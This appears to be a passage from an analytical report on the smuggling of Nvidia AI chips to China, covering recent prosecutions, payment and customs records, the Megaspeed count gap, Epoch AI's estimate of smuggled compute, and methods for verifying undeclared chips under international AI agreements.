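In the Florida indictment, prosecutors allege that four people used Janford Realtor, a Tampa company, to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further exports, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s. The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million in transfers from China to fund the scheme.

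Janford Realtor never took part in a property deal, according to prosecutors. An estate agent buying AI chips is a clear example of goods that do not fit the buyer's business, but its bank may not have known about the chips. Foreigners buy homes in Florida, and a transfer from China to Janford Realtor could easily have looked like a deposit on one. Payments from Janford to an electronics dealer would have looked stranger, and one of the defendants owned the Alabama electronics company that allegedly supplied the chips.

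All four defendants face a charge of conspiracy to commit money laundering. Hon Ning Ho, who co-owned Janford Realtor, faces nine further laundering counts, and Brian Raymond, the Alabama supplier, faces seven. US money laundering law covers hiding the profits of a crime, but also sending money into the country to promote certain crimes, including smuggling goods out of it. In the second case, the money need not come from a crime. Each transfer can be charged as a separate count with a maximum of 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for a smuggling count. Payment records can therefore add to the charges as well as help prove them. The Justice Department has not said whether payment records also started the investigation.

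### Comparing who paid with who received the goods

Customs and bank records are most useful together. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people over exports by ALX Solutions. They had found at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025). The freight companies never paid ALX Solutions, which instead received payments from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. The export papers alone show only sales to Malaysia and Singapore, and having Chinese customers is legal, but together the records suggest that the named receivers were not the real buyers. These are allegations, but investigators could repeat this simple comparison for any exporter whose accounts they can obtain.

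Comparing payments with the declared route works less well when the money follows the same route as the goods. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns the Californian computer dealer EarthMade. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced an indictment for smuggling servers of that value to China. Prosecutors say that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024 (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). The servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore, so a payment from Malaysia matched the declared route. But it is odd that the payers were shipping companies, which earn their money by carrying other people's goods and have no obvious need for $176 million worth of servers.

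The indictment alleges that in one transaction Lui had 27 servers, priced at about $7.6 million, sent to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say that another member of the conspiracy later admitted to an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. If prosecutors can prove that admission, it is stronger evidence of the destination than the payments are. The charges include conspiracy to commit money laundering, but it is not public whether a bank reported the transfers when they arrived.

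### What banks cannot see

All these sellers and their banks were in the United States. A distributor in Taiwan that sells servers to a front company in Malaysia may use two Asian banks, neither of which files SARs with FinCEN. Both countries have their own reporting systems, but banks there look mainly for breaches of local law. If the parties pay in dollars, the transfer will probably pass through an American correspondent bank, which handles payments for foreign banks and must report suspicious transactions. That bank sees the names and the amount, but neither company is its customer, and it may have no description of the goods.

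A patient smuggler can also make the payments look ordinary. A trading company with a few years of real business that buys electronics from a regular supplier at the usual price gives a bank little reason to investigate. Hao Global was less careful. After ten years of inactivity, it spent tens of millions of dollars in a few months.

The reverse problem is that many honest companies do things that are on the list of red flags. For example, Nvidia's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 attributed $23.7 billion of revenue to Singapore, or 18 per cent of the $130.5 billion total, based on where customers were billed. Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing and that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent of revenue. So products worth at least $21 billion were billed to Singapore and delivered somewhere else.

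By itself, the Singapore figure is almost no evidence of smuggling, although people have cited it as such. Large companies often buy through a regional office and have the goods delivered to a data centre in another country. The accounts do not show where the servers went, so they cannot rule out smuggling either. The 2023 notice treats payments from possible transshipment points as a red flag, and a bank that applied it mechanically would flag close to a fifth of Nvidia's sales. Banks also have an incentive to report when in doubt, since regulators can punish them for missing a suspicious payment and the law protects them from lawsuits over the reports they file. BIS then has to sort through the reports.

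### Who follows up the reports

BIS has been short of staff for this work. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), quoted in CyberScoop, described "chronic underresourcing" and said that one shipment of high-end chips had cost more than the agency's annual enforcement budget. The Wire China reported in early 2026 that BIS employees had been leaving steadily since the start of 2025.

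Congress has since approved an extra $44 million for BIS, with provision for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, May 2026). The Trump administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal year 2027, which would double the workforce devoted to export controls. That implies a current staff of roughly 540, including people who write rules and process licences. New agents need time to learn the work, and a lawyer Gerut interviewed said most investigations take years.

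The proposals in Grunewald and Fist's 2025 study for CNAS included more funding and stricter due diligence by companies that sell chips. The government has adopted part of the due diligence proposal in the customer screening it requires for H200 sales and in the licence rule of November 2026. Careful sellers can stop a deal before there is a payment to trace. In a case from March 2026, prosecutors allege that three men tried to order 750 servers for $170 million using a false Thai end user, and that one company's compliance controls stopped the order. Lenovo's staff also asked Hsu about the end user, but he lied. Asking about the end user helps only if someone checks the answer, for example by requesting proof that the named data centre exists and has ordered the servers.

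The third proposal was to reward whistleblowers. Members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to do this in 2025, but BIS still had no such programme when Grunewald spoke to The Wire China in early 2026. He said that the person who reported the New Jersey warehouse did so "out of the goodness of their heart", and that informants should ideally receive a share of the penalty. A warehouse worker or an accountant may know things that banks and customs offices don't, so rewards look like a cheap way to get better leads.

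How much the share is worth depends heavily on what it is taken from. Gerut counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over smuggled semiconductor technology in the 12 months to May 2026. About $347 million of that came from two large American companies, Applied Materials and Cadence, in cases about chipmaking equipment and design technology. A front company with a vacant office may have no money left to pay a fine, but the government may still be able to seize its stock. In the investigation that caught Hao Global, the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, and a tenth of that would have been more than $5 million.

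## Physical counts, estimates of the total and undeclared compute

Customs and bank records can show that a company bought a thousand servers, but someone has to visit and count them to find out whether the company still has them. Officials make such visits, called end-use checks, to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Sellers also inspect their customers' sites.

### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count

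The largest known gap between import records and a count concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia hardware in Malaysia and Indonesia. Customs data from those two countries, analysed by Bloomberg in December 2025, show that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 GPUs since its founding in 2023, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that the roughly 50,000 unexplained GPUs are worth about $1.7 billion.

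All of this could be innocent. Servers can sit in a warehouse for months while builders finish the data centre, and *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, in The New York Times, reported that US workers found some of Megaspeed's Nvidia orders still in boxes at a Malaysian technology park. Megaspeed also had a reason to buy early, because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to start on 15 May 2025. It made most of its purchases in the six weeks before that date, according to MEXC's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a repost of a summary of Bloomberg's article. Another batch arrived in November, perhaps after Nvidia had finished counting. A server that moves from Malaysia to Indonesia can also appear in both countries' import records, and anyone who estimates GPU totals from these records has to assume how many GPUs each server or board holds.

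The published numbers also don't quite fit together. More than half of the imported GPUs, at least 68,000, were Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. No more than 68,000 were older models, so a catalogue of 86,000 should have included at least 18,000 Blackwells. Yet MEXC reports that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. The others may have been in warehouses, or the two figures may come from different visits. It is safer to treat the 50,000 as a rough figure.

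Nvidia says it has found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. An Nvidia official said that the company had also inspected the warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the stored chips accounted for the difference. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia stated that the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it made the weaker claim that it had identified "substantially" all of them, and said it would visit again. Bloomberg found no clear proof that any chips had gone to China.

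Even a complete count of Megaspeed's servers would not show whether it is really a Chinese company, which US investigators are also asking. If it is, sellers needed a licence for its servers even if all of them are still in Malaysia. Thairath Online reports that Megaspeed began as a subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company and had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. Its imports since then have cost about 800 times that amount. Customers may have paid in advance, but Megaspeed has not explained where the money came from.

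### The US and Singapore inquiries

The Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) described the US investigation, which Commerce opened in 2024, in a joint statement on 17 November 2026. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers did an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The departments did not say what the check found. If the listing took effect at once, the batch that arrived in November must have come from earlier orders or from somebody else's stock.

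The Justice Department then took the lead in what is now a criminal investigation. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts further details of the handover reported by the New York Times. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS agents on the case, saying that a senior Commerce official had allowed the contact. The agents declined to meet him, and the official told them to handle the case strictly according to the rules. Some officials still feared that the contact could taint the case. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work.

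This sequence doesn't show that the emails caused the pause, since prosecutors may have had ordinary reasons for wanting to handle the case alone. In their joint statement, the two departments promised to correct inaccurate reporting but didn't mention the emails or the pause.

Singapore police have questioned Megaspeed's founder in their own inquiry. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). No charges had been made public by 1 December 2026. After more than two years, investigators with access to the seller's records and the buyer's premises have not said publicly whether the chips are missing.

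### When the count itself is false

A count can match the sales records and still be wrong. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Supermicro: co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan-based manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their end user. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 alone. They did not name the buyer, but Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) places it in Bangkok, so it does not seem to be Megaspeed.

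Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew. They put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. The defendants allegedly got the holds lifted, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to show that the buyer had enough data-centre space. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say the inspectors were looking at dummies, non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. When Commerce Department officials came to inspect in December, they allegedly saw some of the same dummies with altered serial-number labels.

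Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November and reports that Sun must testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large. Supermicro is not a defendant. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but does not show how many of the servers reached China or what Liaw knew.

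A working server is harder to fake than a box or a label, so inspectors could pick servers at random and switch them on. If a share *f* of the servers are dummies, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. A 97 per cent chance requires a sample of five if half the servers are dummies, and about 30 if a tenth are. The inspectors must choose the servers themselves, and they need power and some technical help on site, which can be hard to arrange in a warehouse. For installed servers, inspectors could also check the electricity meter, because 2,107 of them would draw 20 to 30 megawatts.

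### Epoch's estimate of the total

Individual cases are little help in estimating the total number of chips smuggled into China. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts for more than one and an A100 for less. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. It leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

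Epoch combined two estimates to reach this figure. For the first, it listed the public allegations of chip diversion from 2024 and 2025, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them because some may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch simulated this calculation many times with different values for each uncertain input, and the median result was 530,000.

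Epoch attributes about 141,000 H100-equivalents to the Supermicro case and 111,000 to Megaspeed, together 89 per cent of the total. Its ranges reflect how uncertain both figures are. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers went to China, and its range for Megaspeed starts at zero. Even so, the total would fall by more than a third if Nvidia accounted for every Megaspeed chip.

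The second method starts from the market in China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year, which it put at between 204 and 12,000, and added a share for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000 chips, with an upper end of 2.3 million.

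Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent. But several smugglers interviewed by journalists are on both lists, and some of the servers on sale in China may well be those in the Supermicro indictment. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published interval.

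### The assumed detection rate

The most important input on the diversion side is the share of smuggling that has come to light. Suppose, purely for illustration, that investigators had detected 140,000 smuggled chips:

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | 175,000 |
| 60% | 233,000 |
| 25% | 560,000 |
| 10% | 1,400,000 |

The same evidence supports totals that differ by a factor of eight, depending on the assumed detection rate. Epoch uses a median rate of about 25 per cent, based partly on the rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argues that smugglers are easier to detect than to intercept, because one arrest can reveal years of earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for AI chips. Epoch gives its range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote. The difference mostly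 affects the low end of the estimated total.

The detection rate also depends on the method. C4ADS found 50 shipments in trade data, worth $13.4 million in total, or about half a per cent of the sales in the Supermicro indictment. A rate of 25 per cent is plausible only for all sources combined, including informants, company audits and seized phones.

### Why the estimates resemble each other

Two earlier estimates are in the same region. One is Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, published by CNAS. The other is by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Epoch's comparison gives these medians, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets:

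| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch's totals are higher than CNAS's mainly in H100-equivalents, because Epoch assumes that smugglers brought in newer models. For 2024, it assumes that 83 per cent of the chips were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67 per cent in the CNAS estimate.

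The three estimates share inputs, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent estimates would be. Zakaria projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward. Epoch borrowed the CNAS ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and the number of chips each one handles. If journalists misjudged the Chinese market that year, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. Epoch's list of diversion cases is the only large component not derived from the CNAS model, and it depends heavily on two unresolved investigations.

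### Looking for chips that a state has not declared

Under an international agreement on AI, inspectors would have to look for undeclared compute, meaning chips that a state or company should have reported but did not. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed, Miller and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways of detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres. It classes customs data analysis and financial intelligence as national technical means, which are methods that need little or no access to the suspected country. This group also includes satellite images, energy monitoring and whistleblowers.

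The customs records worth having are those of other countries. A government that plans to cheat can falsify its own import figures or leave the goods out of them, but it can't easily change what Taiwan recorded as an export. It could still buy through front companies in third countries, as smugglers do now, and would have more money and better cover than they do.

Financial intelligence is also weaker against a cheating government than against a private buyer like Alan Hao Hsu, who had to use banks he did not control. A government can pay from a secret budget through a state bank, and if the chips come from a domestic factory, the money never leaves the country. Large foreign purchases would be harder to hide, because the seller's bank would be outside the government's control and 100,000 H100s would cost $2.25 billion at the $22,500 per chip that Hsu's company paid.

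### The chip balance

Inspectors could also take the number of AI chips ever produced worldwide and subtract those that states have declared and those that have broken or been scrapped. The remainder is undeclared, lost or miscounted. For a single country, they would add imports to domestic production and subtract exports, which requires customs data.

Small errors in large numbers make the estimate of missing chips unreliable. If manufacturers report 10 million chips, states declare 9.2 million and owners have retired 500,000, then 300,000 are unaccounted for. But if the production figure could be off by 2 per cent and the retirement figure by 20 per cent, the true number could be anywhere from zero to 600,000. By Epoch's central estimate, chips smuggled into China through 2025 amount to roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so a world balance with an error of 3 per cent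 could miss them entirely.

Nvidia and TSMC know fairly precisely how many chips they have made. They know less about where the chips are, since a significant share of Nvidia's hardware passes through intermediaries, as Epoch AI notes in its work on chip ownership. The AI chips China makes itself are a worse problem, because they cross no border on their way to a Chinese data centre and the only production records belong to the state under inspection or to its companies. Foreign inspectors could estimate output from the machinery and materials a factory imports, but they would have to guess how many of its chips work, a figure that manufacturers guard closely.

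Old stock weakens the balance further, because owners have bought, resold and scrapped chips for years without having to tell anyone. An agreement would therefore start with an incomplete inventory. A state could also declare 50,000 chips scrapped and move them to another building. Inspectors could insist on watching chips being destroyed from then on, but they could not check what happened to those already written off. The problem would ease a little over time, because old chips become less useful and a register of serial numbers from the factory onwards would cover a growing share of the total.

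A large hidden stock of chips would need a lot of electricity. The 100,000 H100s in the example would fill 12,500 servers and draw 125 to 175 megawatts, not counting cooling. Energy monitoring or satellites could detect that much power use at a single site. If the chips were spread over a hundred sites, each site would draw less than 2 megawatts, about as much as a factory.

Later proposals rely more on the chips themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, which use security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Much of the technology still needs to be built or tested. The devices would mainly help inspectors check how a state uses its declared chips, because a state would not attach them to servers it was hiding.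 Human sources look more promising for finding hidden chips.

The smaller the cluster an agreement forbids, the better the records need to be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) proposes that any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents should be in a monitored facility. That is about two ordinary servers, worth about $600,000. Trade statistics could not reveal a purchase of that size, and a bank would have little reason to notice it. A limit of 100,000 chips would be far easier to police with existing records.
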